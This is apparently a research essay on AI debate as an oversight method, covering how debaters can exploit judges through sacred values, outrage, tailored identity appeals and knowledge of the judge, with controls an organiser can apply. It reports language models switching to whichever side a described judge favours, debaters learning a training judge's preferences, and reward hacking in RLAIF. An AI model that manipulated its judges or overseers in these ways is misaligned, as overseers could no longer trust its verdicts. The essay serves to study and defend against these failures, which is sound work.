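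The second experiment is more relevant to debate. Each of 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. In the taboo version, Robert could pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save Johnny, aged five, or spend the money on things like equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver and two dying boys. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others that he made it only after long thought. The table gives average outrage at his decision, from 1 to 7:

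| | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo choice, saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo choice, kept the money | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic choice, either boy | 4.37 | 3.18 |

When Robert had to choose between saving Johnny and saving money, most people wanted him to save Johnny. But even when he did, they were much angrier with him if he had thought about it for a long time. When he had to choose between two boys, thinking for a long time made people less angry. They seem to have taken deliberation as a sign of respect when both options were sacred, but of corruption when one of them was money.

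This puts a debater who defends a spending limit at a disadvantage. She has to discuss the price of a life for several turns, and the more carefully she does so, the more she resembles the version of Robert who hesitated. Her opponent only has to say that life is priceless. This is an inference, because Tetlock and colleagues studied reactions to a decision-maker rather than a debater, but the same reaction could easily affect a verdict.

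### A hospital budget

Suppose a hospital has $20 million to spend on saving lives. A transplant costs $1 million and saves one child. Better infection control saves one patient for every $100,000. Alice argues that the hospital should spend no more than $500,000 to save any one life, which rules out transplants. Bob argues that it should never refuse a patient a transplant because of the cost.

If *n* children need transplants and Bob's policy pays for them all, the number of lives saved is

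L = n + (20 − n) / 0.1 = 200 − 9n

where 20 is the budget and 0.1 the cost of saving a life through infection control, both in millions of dollars. With eight children, Bob's policy saves 128 people: the eight children and 120 others. Alice's saves 200 people but none of the eight children. Under either policy, some people die whom the hospital could have saved by spending its money differently.

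Bob's policy also has a limit, although he doesn't state it. If 21 children needed transplants, the hospital could pay for only 20 and would have nothing left for infection control. His policy would then give the transplants to the first 20 children to arrive.

Bob has some good replies. He can question whether infection control would really save so many people, since the first few million dollars probably do more good than the last. He can argue that the hospital owes more to a child already in its care than to someone who might fall ill next year, or that the city should raise the budget. But he can also win by calling Alice a monster for putting a price on a child's life. He could tell a progressive judge that her limit is a form of austerity, and a conservative judge that it lets officials decide who deserves to live. He could say either without mentioning the 80 people who would die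 under his policy but not under hers.

Alice can respond by describing the choice as tragic, with ten patients' lives on one side and one child's on the other. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a trade they would otherwise find outrageous once someone presents it as routine or tragic. In earlier work that Tetlock and colleagues describe, people softened their opposition to organ sales if convinced that sales would save lives and that the poor would get help buying organs and not be driven to sell their own.

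If the money would save ten patients, Alice's description corrects the judge's understanding of the choice. If it would pay for new offices, she is using a sacred value as dishonestly as Bob is. So the assessor needs to find out where the money would go.

### How firm are sacred values?

If a judge would drop her refusal to trade after a moment's thought, a verdict that depends on it won't meet the standard of reflective endorsement. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) propose that "protected" values, which people refuse to trade, come from rules about actions and not only from concern about results. For example, people who hold forests sacred say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase wouldn't affect any forest.

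Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested how well such values survive questioning. In their first experiment, students considered 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or electing a politician who had made racist comments, and called 57% of them unacceptable whatever the benefits. When asked to imagine a benefit great enough to make these actions acceptable, the students thought of one in about half the cases, but they changed only about 10% of their absolute answers.

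In a later experiment with a comparison group, the share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on the items for which people had to look for counterexamples, and barely changed on the others. People also refused less often when the risk was small. Some participants said they would accept a genetically modified wheat only if it did no harm. Yet when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, they approved it in 43% of cases, compared with about 8% when the chance of harm was one in ten.

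Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". But participants still gave many absolute answers after the questioning, and these participants, mostly students and internet users, had little at stake. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin (2004) found that people with strong protected values made the same choices whether the experimenters described the outcomes as gains or losses, while people with few such values were easily swayed by the wording. A judge with a sacred value may therefore be harder to manipulate through wording than other judges.

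Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed people with much more at stake: 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each participant saw a hypothetical peace deal that required a painful concession. A third saw only the concession and its promise of peace, a third also saw a material benefit, and a third also saw a symbolic concession from the other side. One deal shown to settlers required Israel to give up 99% of the West Bank. The added benefit was $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years, and the symbolic concession was that Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return.

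Everyone opposed the concessions, but some would have accepted them for a large enough benefit, and the material offer reduced these people's anger and support for violence. Others ruled out the concession whatever the benefit (46% of the settlers and 54% of the students), and the same offer made them angrier and more supportive of violence. Symbolic concessions reduced their anger. Among Palestinian students who held the issue sacred, for example, an Israeli concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. Scott Atran writes for the Library of Social Science (2018) that he and his colleagues also found that material offers backfired among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. These findings are based on what people said about imagined deals, not what they did.

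A debater can therefore lose support by improving its own offer. Suppose Alice wants to build on a war cemetery and adds $5 million for the families of the dead. A judge who regards the ground as sacred may see a bribe and turn further against her. An assessor can test for this reaction by showing the proposal with the payment to some judges and without it to similar judges. If support is lower with the payment, the judges are probably treating the choice as a taboo trade-off. They may have good reason to, so the test doesn't show who is right.

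### What outrage does to an argument

A debater can also provoke outrage through its choice of words. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted moral-emotional words, such as "hate", which appear in both a dictionary of moral words and one of emotional words. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets, so three would be associated with about 73% more (1.2³ = 1.73). For gun control and climate change, the effect was stronger among people who shared the politics of the tweet's author. A debate format that rewards arguments for persuading people across political camps might therefore give debaters less reason to provoke outrage.

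Angry messages don't always spread further. In tweets about same-sex marriage, those with positive moral-emotional words got more retweets and those with negative ones got fewer. Studies of emotional words in general are also mixed. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* found that tweets with positive words got more retweets and that negative words made no clear difference, while *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* found the opposite in tweets about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri.

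The original finding has also drawn criticism. In 2021 Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn reported that counting moral-emotional words predicted retweets no better than a deliberately absurd model that counted the letters X, Y and Z. People retweet messages for many reasons besides finding them convincing, so even a reliable effect on retweets would be weak evidence about what persuades judges.

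In another 2021 study, William Brady and other colleagues found that Twitter users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage expressed more of it later. Debaters will probably learn the same habit in training if angry language wins even slightly more often, whether or not the anger fits the facts.

### When outrage is apt

Outrage can also be a correct response to a serious wrong. If Alice proposed selling places on the transplant list to the highest bidder, an angry judge would have noticed that patients have an equal claim to treatment, which a count of lives saved leaves out. An organiser who discounted all angry verdicts would favour whichever debater could describe a wrong most calmly.

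Refusing to trade can also be a considered moral view. Baron and Leshner quote the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who criticises cost-benefit analysis for ignoring the possibility that some goods are of a higher kind that people shouldn't trade for lower ones. They also describe an argument that even someone who cares only about consequences can accept. Most political terrorists believe they are serving the greater good, and almost all have been wrong, so it is better never to commit terrorism, even when it seems justified. An absolute rule protects people from misjudging exceptions, and a judge may want that protection when a skilled debater argues for one.

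Another experiment by Tetlock and colleagues shows that people can refuse to use a fact without denying it. Students read about an insurance executive who could charge more in towns with more house fires and break-ins. Students with liberal views on race objected more strongly when they learned that most people in the high-risk towns were Black. They were no more likely than other students to dispute the statistics, but they were more likely to say that using them would be wrong even if they were accurate. In a further experiment, Christian fundamentalists rejected suggestions that chance could have changed the life of Jesus, yet accepted similar reasoning about ordinary people.

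An assessor can distinguish apt outrage from exploited outrage by checking whether its target is part of only one side's policy. Only Alice's policy includes selling places on the transplant list, so anger about that is a reason to prefer Bob's. In the hospital debate, both policies involve letting patients die for lack of money, so a judge who rejects Alice's policy for that reason alone has no grounds for choosing Bob's. She might still prefer Bob's because she thinks a child in front of her has a stronger claim than a future patient, but then she can give that as her reason.

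### Rules for the organiser

The most useful rule is to make both debaters state the trade-offs of their own policies before they argue. They should answer the same questions in the same plain style:

| Question | Alice: a limit of $500,000 per life | Bob: no refusals because of cost |
|---|---|---|
| How many people does the budget save? | 200 | 128 |
| Who loses compared with the other policy? | Eight children who need transplants | 80 patients whom infection control would have saved |
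| Who goes without if demand rises? | Anyone whose treatment costs more than the limit | Whoever arrives after the money runs out |
| What would the money otherwise buy? | Transplants | Infection control |

Each debater can challenge the other's answers, and the organiser should check any claim that money will save lives. It is better for the organiser to read the finished table to the judge, so that neither debater brings up the price of a life. She can test whether this matters by reading the table to some judges and having Alice present it to others. If Alice's policy gets less support when Alice presents the table, some judges are probably punishing her for raising the subject.

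The organiser should also ask for separate verdicts on the policy and the speaker. The judge first says which policy she supports and why, and then whether either debater said something objectionable. In training, only the verdict on the policy should decide who wins. It helps to remind the judge that the debaters didn't choose their sides, so defending a spending limit isn't evidence of callousness. The separation will be imperfect. In the hospital experiment, people's outrage at Robert's decision and their wish to punish him had a correlation of 0.63, even though the experimenters asked about them separately.

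When a judge says that no benefit could justify a policy, the organiser can ask Baron and Leshner's questions: whether the judge can think of any benefit that would be great enough, whether she would accept a one-in-a-million risk of the same harm, and what she would do if the other policy also violated something she holds sacred. The organiser should ask these questions because a debater would ask them only about values that weakened its case. Judges who accept the trade should get similar questions, such as whether any amount of harm would make them refuse. If a judge still refuses after answering, the organiser should record the refusal as the judge's considered view and stop pressing.

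Finally, judges should be able to wait before giving a verdict, ideally until the next day. The case for waiting mainly assumes that anger fades faster than a good reason does. But waiting could make a judge uncomfortable, since people thought worse of Robert for taking a long time to choose between money and a child's life. The organiser can avoid this by giving every judge the same delay, so that nobody seems to be hesitating. In training, where delaying thousands of verdicts would be slow, she can instead ask a random sample of judges to decide again a day later and check how often the angriest verdicts change.

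## Limiting what debaters know about the judge

A debater needs to know something about a judge to choose the moral frame, party cue or sacred value most likely to sway her. An organiser can therefore weaken these tactics by limiting what debaters learn about her. This takes work and can make a debate less useful, so the organiser needs to know how much debaters gain from personal information. Most experiments have found a small gain or no clear gain, although few of them resemble an AI debate.

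### How a debater learns about its judge

A debater can learn about the judge most directly from a profile in its prompt. The profile might state the judge's age, job or party, perhaps because the organiser hoped this would help the debater explain things clearly.

The judge also reveals information through her questions. If she asks Bob how long local families have waited for a shelter bed, he learns something about her concerns, and her wording may hint at her politics. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which AI systems inferred personal attributes from people's social media posts and other online traces.

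A debater can also learn from past verdicts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 56,283 conversations in which an AI system had tried to change someone's political opinion, so that it could predict which replies would work. The persuading system then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points for open-source models and about 0.6 points for models from leading developers. The predicting model mainly learned what persuades people in general because the conversations came from many people, but a debater with a long record of one judge's verdicts could learn what persuades that judge.

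Finally, a debater can adapt to a judge through training, even if no one describes the judge to it. If one judge model scores every debate and favours arguments from fairness, training makes the debater argue from fairness more often. Removing judge profiles from the debater's prompt does not undo this.

### What knowing the judge could be worth

Suppose Bob can defend priority for residents by appealing to fairness or to loyalty. Fairness works better on 60% of judges, and loyalty works better on the other 40%. Bob's best strategy is always to argue from fairness if he knows only these percentages, but knowing which kind of judge he faces lets him choose the appeal that works better on that judge.

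This doesn't mean that he wins 40 points more often. Suppose he wins 55% of debates when his frame fits the judge and 50% when it doesn't. Without the knowledge he wins 53% (0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 50), and with it he wins 55%. In general, his gain is

(1 − *p*) × *d*

where *p* is the share of judges who prefer the more popular frame and *d* is how much a fitting frame adds to his chance of winning. The gain is small if most judges respond to the same arguments, or if fitting the frame makes little difference.

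Real profiles are also imperfect. Suppose a profile lets Bob guess the judge's type correctly 70% of the time, whichever type she is. If he follows the guess, his argument fits 70% of judges, only 10 points more than if he ignored the profile and argued from fairness to everyone. If the guess is right 60% of the time or less, he does at least as well by ignoring it. A party label may well be this uninformative, since Feinberg and Willer found only a moderate correlation between people's politics and how much weight they put on fairness.

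### Do debaters choose the judge's side?

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would adapt to a judge described to them. They first asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time. They asked each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. They treated these answers as the models' prior beliefs, but acknowledge that this is a weak measure of belief.

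The researchers then told each model that its goal was to convince a judge, and asked which side it wanted to defend. They described a judge whose views conflicted with the model's earlier answer. For example, a model that had put duty ahead of retribution might face a vindictive judge who sympathised with vigilantes. All four models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, but they rarely switched when the researchers left out the description. Claude and Gemini switched more in consultancy, where they had no opponent, and the two OpenAI models switched more in debate.

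This shows that models will use a profile to choose a side, but not that doing so helps them win. Only the debaters saw the description. The actual judge, the weaker model Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective. A debater might therefore have written for a vigilante while a neutral reader decided the result. The instructions also made winning the main goal, so it isn't surprising that the models used the description. In most debate protocols the organiser assigns the sides, so a debater with a profile can only adapt its arguments.

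The models then debated each other in three turns each of about 200 words. All four were more persuasive when they defended the side that matched their prior answer. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own views are another plausible explanation. When both debaters wrote their turns simultaneously, the judge picked the same side of a given question in 84.5% of repeated trials, whichever models were arguing, and the researchers suspect that the judge's views mattered a lot. If the judge shared the debaters' views, they would win more often on the side they believed in, even without arguing it any better.

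Consistent with this explanation, the debaters won more often with arguments that GPT-5 rated worse. When GPT-5 compared the same model's arguments for both sides, it rated those against the model's prior answer as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Debaters could also easily adapt to a judge with such stable preferences during training, because the same kinds of argument would keep winning.

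### Does personal information make AI more persuasive?

Four studies compared AI persuasion with and without personal information. Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans each debate either GPT-4 or another person for about 10 minutes, and gave some opponents the participant's demographic details. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write single messages on four political issues. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 1,800 people each, one on immigration and one on schools. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study covered 76,977 British participants and 707 issues. They gave the model the person's opinion and reasons in its prompt, and also trained models on personal data.

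In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked instead whether AI could beat skilled human persuaders. The table includes their result for comparison.

| Study | Personal information | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and party | GPT-4 without it | Odds of greater agreement 49% higher (margin from −3% to +128%) |
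| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic and political attributes | An untargeted GPT-4 message | Opinion moved 4.8 points against 6.2, not a reliable difference |
| Argyle and colleagues | Answers from the start of the survey | A generic GPT-4 message | No clear difference |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinions and reasons, sometimes with demographics and politics | The same methods without it | 0.43 points more persuasive (margin from 0.22 to 0.64) |
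| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Effect not tested | Elite human debaters | AI 4.6 points more persuasive |

In Salvi and colleagues' study, GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with human opponents who had no such information. People often cite this figure as evidence of a large effect, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the information. The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the information than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in an *Author Correction* (2026) that this was a calculation error, and the corrected result is not significant (*P* = 0.07).

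The results conflict less than they seem to, because Salvi and colleagues' estimate is imprecise. They ran only 50 debates in each of their 12 conditions, so their data are consistent with anything from no benefit to more than double the odds. Argyle and colleagues could have detected a difference of 2 points, and the 2025 Hackenburg study much smaller ones.

The type of information may also matter. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that ChatGPT could write effective messages matched to psychological traits, including personality and moral foundations. Most of the weak results come from studies of demographic and political information, which may be a poorer guide to what persuades someone. But *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of this research, says it is too early to conclude that psychological information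 works better, because the studies differ in many other ways. Some of the positive results also measure what people said they intended to do rather than what they did.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest other reasons targeting might fail. The best arguments for a policy may appeal to almost everyone, in which case *p* in the formula above is close to 1. GPT-4 may also misjudge what particular groups believe, or write to a stereotype. Their results on support for NATO show that a wrong guess can make a message less persuasive. Messages written for the participant's actual attributes moved opinion by 5.6 points, and messages written for the wrong attributes moved it by 1.0. The untargeted message moved it most, by 8.4 points.

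Suppose judges' opinions follow a bell curve centred on the point where the verdict changes, with a standard deviation of 25 points. A 0.43-point gain would then change about 7 verdicts in 1,000. That hardly matters to one councillor, but it could add up in training.

None of the five studies in the table had a person judge two AI debaters. In a debate, an opponent might expose a targeted appeal and reduce the gain from targeting, or a debater trained for longer might learn to use profiles better. Hackenburg and Margetts agree in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that their result doesn't rule out AI personalising persuasion effectively.

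### How much debaters say may matter more

In the 2026 Hackenburg study, the AI systems' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the elite debaters. The systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to roughly human length and speed, that number fell to about 12 and the systems became 4.2 points less persuasive. That drop is about ten times the gain from personal information in the 2025 study. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

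Both sides in an AI debate can write quickly, and the judge has limited time to check their claims, even though each side can challenge the other's. An organiser who hides the judge's profile should therefore also limit the length of each turn or the number of claims in it. These limits may force a debater to leave out a qualification or a good reply.

### Four controls and what they cost

These controls are inferred from how debaters learn about judges. None of the experiments above tested them in a debate between two AI systems.

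Debaters should receive no information about the judge's party, religion, background or past votes. Without it, they can't adjust an explanation to what the judge knows, so they may bore a housing lawyer or confuse a new councillor. The organiser can avoid most of this by giving every debater the same general description of the judge, such as "an adult with no legal training who has 20 minutes".

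The question may still contain clues to the judge's politics, such as the name of her town. To check, the organiser can show a separate model everything the debaters will see and ask it to guess each judge's party. If 60% of the judges belong to one party, a model that always names that party will be right 60% of the time, so only accuracy above 60% would suggest that the material reveals party. The test needs about 180 judges to distinguish 70% accuracy from 60% at a 5% significance level and 80% power.

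Warning the judge is not a good substitute for limiting what debaters know. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements tailored to people's personalities. The tailored advertisements kept a persuasive advantage even when people saw the warnings.

**The organiser can draw the judge after the debaters have written their arguments.** Even a debater that knows everyone on the panel then has to write for the panel as a whole. In the earlier example, Bob's arguments would again fit 60% of judges, or only 50% if the organiser balances the panel so that half prefer each frame.

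Selecting judges at random makes the result depend on who is selected. If 60% of the panel would side with Alice, she wins 60% of the time with one random judge. With a majority vote of 15 random judges, she wins 79% of the time, but the judges have 15 times as much to read in total. On a value question, the organiser should report how the judges split, because a majority doesn't make the answer correct. Random selection also doesn't work for advice to a particular councillor, who has to make the decision herself.

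**The organiser can have the judge's questions reworded so that they reveal less about her views.** The judge submits her questions in writing and doesn't share her current view. Someone else then rewrites the questions in neutral language and sends them to both debaters. For example, "Why should our own people go to the back of the queue?" and "Why are we turning desperate people away?" could both become "How would each policy change waiting times for residents and newcomers?" If several judges are reading the same debate, the organiser can combine their questions so that debaters can't tell who asked what.

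Limiting what debaters know about the judge may have a substantial downside, because answering someone's doubts is a legitimate way to persuade them. In the 2025 Hackenburg study, conversations with two AI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation, so it is uncertain how much would be lost. Rewriting the judge's questions also takes time and may remove their point. The judge should see the new wording and be able to correct it before it goes to the debaters.

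Developers can rotate several judge models and groups of people during training, so that debaters can't adapt to one judge's habits. They should also reserve some judges for testing. If a trained debater beats its earlier version 70% of the time with the training judges but only 55% of the time with new ones, much of its improvement probably came from learning what the training judges like. Even with varied judges, debaters can still learn whichever frame most judges prefer.

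Rotating judges makes rewards less consistent, so training may need more debates, and human judges are expensive. Using different models as judges may also add little variety, since Kirgis found that models from six companies on average leaned the same way on moral foundations. Asking one model to play judges with different politics is cheaper, but Hackenburg and Margetts cite research in which models poorly represented the opinions of American demographic groups, so debaters trained this way might learn to persuade stereotypes. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, describes a study in which simulated users predicted that personalised chatbots would greatly increase environmentally friendly behaviour. When real people used them, their behaviour did not change significantly compared with that of people who used chatbots without personalisation. The judges kept for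 testing should therefore include people.

An organiser can test whether the stricter controls are worthwhile by giving the judge's profile to only one of two equally strong debaters, chosen at random, and counting how often that debater wins. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 780 debates at the same significance level and power, with each debater arguing both sides equally often. If no clear advantage appears, she could keep profiles hidden, which has very little downside, but relax the limits on questions, because those limits may prevent the judge from getting useful answers.

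## Checking whether opposing identity appeals cancel out or escalate

Hiding the judge's profile makes it harder to tailor an identity appeal, but a debater can still make one, and its opponent can reply with another. If the two appeals cancel out, an organiser could leave both in the transcript and still trust the verdict. If they escalate, training produces debates that are increasingly about the judge's identity and less about the topic, such as shelter beds. The incentive to escalate is easy to work out, but it is harder to establish whether the appeals would cancel out, because each relevant experiment covers only part of the question.

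### The appeal game

Suppose Alice and Bob have equally good cases, so each wins 50% of the time if they both stick to reasons. An identity appeal that goes unanswered raises a debater's chance of winning to 58.6%. (The 8.6-point gain comes from an experiment on other kinds of rhetoric, so it is only an illustration.) If both debaters make equally strong appeals, they return to 50%. Alice's chances of winning are:

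| | Bob gives only reasons | Bob appeals to identity |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives only reasons | 50% | 41.4% |
| Alice appeals to identity | 58.6% | 50% |

Alice gains 8.6 points by appealing to identity whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. Appealing to identity is therefore a dominant strategy, so we should expect training to make both debaters do it, even though neither ends up ahead.

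An arms race has a similar structure, but the countries have to pay for their weapons, which gives them a reason to sign a treaty. In this game the debaters together lose nothing, because their chances of winning still add up to 100%. The harm falls on the judge and anyone who relies on her verdict, so the organiser can't expect the debaters to restrain themselves.

The two appeals may also fail to cancel, for instance because the judge belongs to one of the camps. If she is conservative, Bob's appeal to conservatives might add 12 points to his chance of winning, while Alice's appeal to progressives adds only 2 points to hers. Both still gain by appealing, but Alice now wins only 40% of the time. With a progressive judge the numbers reverse and Alice wins 60%. Over an evenly split panel, she wins 50%, which looks like cancellation even though every judge has moved towards her own camp.

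Alice could instead look for an appeal that suits the conservative judge, such as one to churchgoers' duty to strangers, and Bob could remind a progressive judge of solidarity with local workers. That might restore the balance, but only if both debaters can find equally strong appeals to the same judge.

Appeals can also take up space that the debaters would have used for reasons. Suppose Alice has the case that the judge would endorse on reflection, and wins 70% of the time when both debaters give only reasons. An appeal takes up half of a debater's words, and Alice's 20-point lead over an even chance shrinks in proportion to the reasons that are lost. Her chances are now:

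| | Bob gives only reasons | Bob appeals to identity |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives only reasons | 70% | 56.4% |
| Alice appeals to identity | 73.6% | 60% |

Appealing is still the dominant strategy for both debaters. The two appeals cancel each other exactly, yet the better case wins 10 percentage points less often than it did without them. Bob, who has the weaker case, now wins 40% of the time instead of 30%, so such a debater can benefit from escalation even when its opponent answers every appeal.

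### How much an unanswered appeal might be worth

The 8.6-point figure comes from Liu and colleagues, who had AI debaters argue about short detective stories. Each debater accused a different suspect, and the researchers knew which one was guilty. They generated one plain debate for each of four stories, plus 64 altered versions in which one side used one of four rhetorical interventions: fixing the judge's attention on early information, reasoning fallaciously, using jargon or adding length. The intervention sometimes helped the debater accusing the culprit and sometimes the one accusing an innocent person. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for a correct verdict.

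Taken together, the interventions moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. Estimates for individual interventions ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant because far fewer people judged each one. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that this general kind of rhetoric can shift verdicts, but weak evidence about any specific intervention.

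The study is even weaker evidence about identity appeals, because it didn't test any. Its debates were about which suspect stole something in a puzzle, and the answer wouldn't matter to a judge's friends. An identity appeal might have a larger effect on a political question, where the judge has a side, or a smaller one if she recognises the appeal and resents it. The researchers also selected the altered debates for their effect on six model judges. They kept a debate if at least one model moved towards the manipulating side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. Without this selection, the rhetoric would probably have moved people less.

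The researchers rewrote only the manipulating side's turns and kept the opponent's turns from the plain debate, so the opponent never reacted to the intervention. The 8.6 points are therefore a fair estimate of the effect of an unanswered appeal. The return to 50% when both debaters appeal is an assumption of the game, and this experiment can't confirm it because no debate had interventions on both sides.

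Exposing an appeal might work better than answering it with another. The 88 participants who correctly identified which side was biased chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. But participants were asked about bias only after giving their verdict, so some may have called a debater biased because they had already decided against it.

Speaking order may matter more than any of the interventions. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater who accused the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second, so they sided with the first speaker about 60% of the time. Each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories could explain part of the gap. Tests of whether two appeals cancel should still swap the order, because an advantage from going first could otherwise be mistaken for a stronger appeal.

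### What happens when people hear both sides

Political scientists have studied a similar question for two decades in experiments on framing, the choice of which consideration to emphasise. A speaker can, for example, present a hate group's rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety. People who hear only one frame tend to move towards it. In 2004 Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault reported that people who heard opposing frames took positions more in line with their own underlying values than people who heard just one. This is encouraging for debates on value questions, because it suggests that a judge can find the position that fits her values once both debaters have made their case, whether she cares more about suffering or about local ties.

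Opposing frames have to be evenly matched to cancel out, though. Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) that a frame's strength mattered more than how often people heard it. In a later experiment by Druckman on a publicly funded casino, people who heard a strong economic argument once moved 41% towards it, even when they also heard weak moral arguments against the casino several times. In this research, a "strong" frame is one that people rate as effective. It may still be a poor argument, so a crude identity appeal could count as strong if it suits its audience.

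*How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* reports the experiments that come closest to two opposing identity appeals. Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus gave 646 American partisans one argument for and one against offshore drilling, and did the same for the DREAM Act, a proposal to let some undocumented immigrants who arrived as children become citizens. Another 138 people had already rated the arguments, so the researchers could pair strong with strong, weak with weak, or strong with weak.

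Some participants saw the arguments without any mention of parties. Others learned that Republicans in Congress tended to favour drilling and Democrats to oppose it, with the positions reversed for the DREAM Act. The researchers told some of the second group that the parties were not far apart and that each had members on both sides. They told the rest that the parties were far apart and that each was united.

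Without party labels, equally strong arguments cancelled out and a strong argument beat a weak one, among both Democrats and Republicans. When people believed the parties were close together, a strong argument still beat a weak one even if the other party endorsed it. People generally followed their own party only when the two arguments were equally strong, and Republicans did so more consistently than Democrats.

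When people believed the parties were far apart, they followed their own party whichever argument was stronger. The table shows how Democrats' support for drilling changed, relative to people who read nothing, when the argument for drilling was strong and the argument against it was weak:

| What participants learned about the parties | Change in Democrats' support for drilling |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About +19% |
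| Republicans favour drilling, but the parties are close | +15% |
| Republicans favour drilling, and the parties are far apart | About −13% |

Republicans showed the same reversal when the stronger argument was against drilling. People in the far-apart condition also rated their own party's argument as more effective, even when everyone else found it weak.

In both conditions with party labels, participants saw two opposing cues, much as a judge would if both debaters appealed to identity. When the parties seemed far apart, Democrats moved one way and Republicans the other, like the progressive and conservative judges in the appeal game. The cues did not cancel out for individual participants, but averaging over both parties would have hidden most of the movement.

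These results suggest that a debater can do more damage by describing the two camps as bitterly divided than by simply naming a party. If each identity appeal makes the division seem deeper, a second appeal could strengthen the first rather than offset it. This is an inference, because the researchers varied a short description of Congress, not the number of appeals. The groups were also small, about 25 people from each party in each condition. The pattern was similar on both issues, but the same people answered both questions, so the second result is not an independent replication.

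### The economic theory of competing persuaders

The economics paper *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), by Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica, models when competition between persuaders helps a listener. Each persuader chooses what evidence to produce, such as which test to run, but can't misreport the result. The listener updates her beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Competition does not always lead persuaders to reveal more. It is certain to reveal at least as much as collusion, regardless of what the persuaders want, only if each of them can bring about any more informative outcome alone, whatever the others do.

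Suppose Alice and Bob are the only debaters in a zero-sum contest, and a judge who knew all the facts about shelter beds would have a 70% chance of siding with Alice. Alice can guarantee herself that 70% chance by revealing all the facts, since Bob can't make the judge forget them. Bob can guarantee himself 30% in the same way. These guarantees add up to 100%, so neither debater can do better by hiding something.

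This argument fails for identity appeals because the judge in the model responds only to information. If Bob tells her that people like her support residents, and this tells her nothing about the policy, her beliefs don't change and the appeal doesn't help him. A real judge may respond anyway. Bob can then do better than 30% even after Alice has revealed every fact, so Alice loses her guarantee.

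The condition on evidence can also fail. Alice can reveal everything only if she has enough room and the judge is patient enough to read it. In a debate with short turns, answering Bob's appeal leaves her fewer words for the waiting-time figures. Debaters can also quote studies selectively or misstate them, though the model assumes they can't. An organiser can bring a debate closer to the model by letting both sides consult the same evidence, checking their quotations and giving each debater some space reserved for facts. None of these measures stops the judge from responding to an appeal that contains no information, so the organiser still has to remove appeals or make sure they don't help a debater win.

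### Training debaters against a fixed judge

The best evidence about how these incentives work in training comes from mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the Google DeepMind team trained one model to play two roles. As Alice it solved problems, and as Bob it argued that Alice's solutions were wrong. A weaker model, which the team never updated, judged whether each solution was correct. For comparison, the team trained a model to convince the same judge without a critic.

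With the critic, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed 2.1 points (45%) of the 4.7-point gap between training alone and training on the answers. The team considers it more important that, after the peak, the model trained through debate stayed near its best while the model trained alone got worse. Keeping the gains matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

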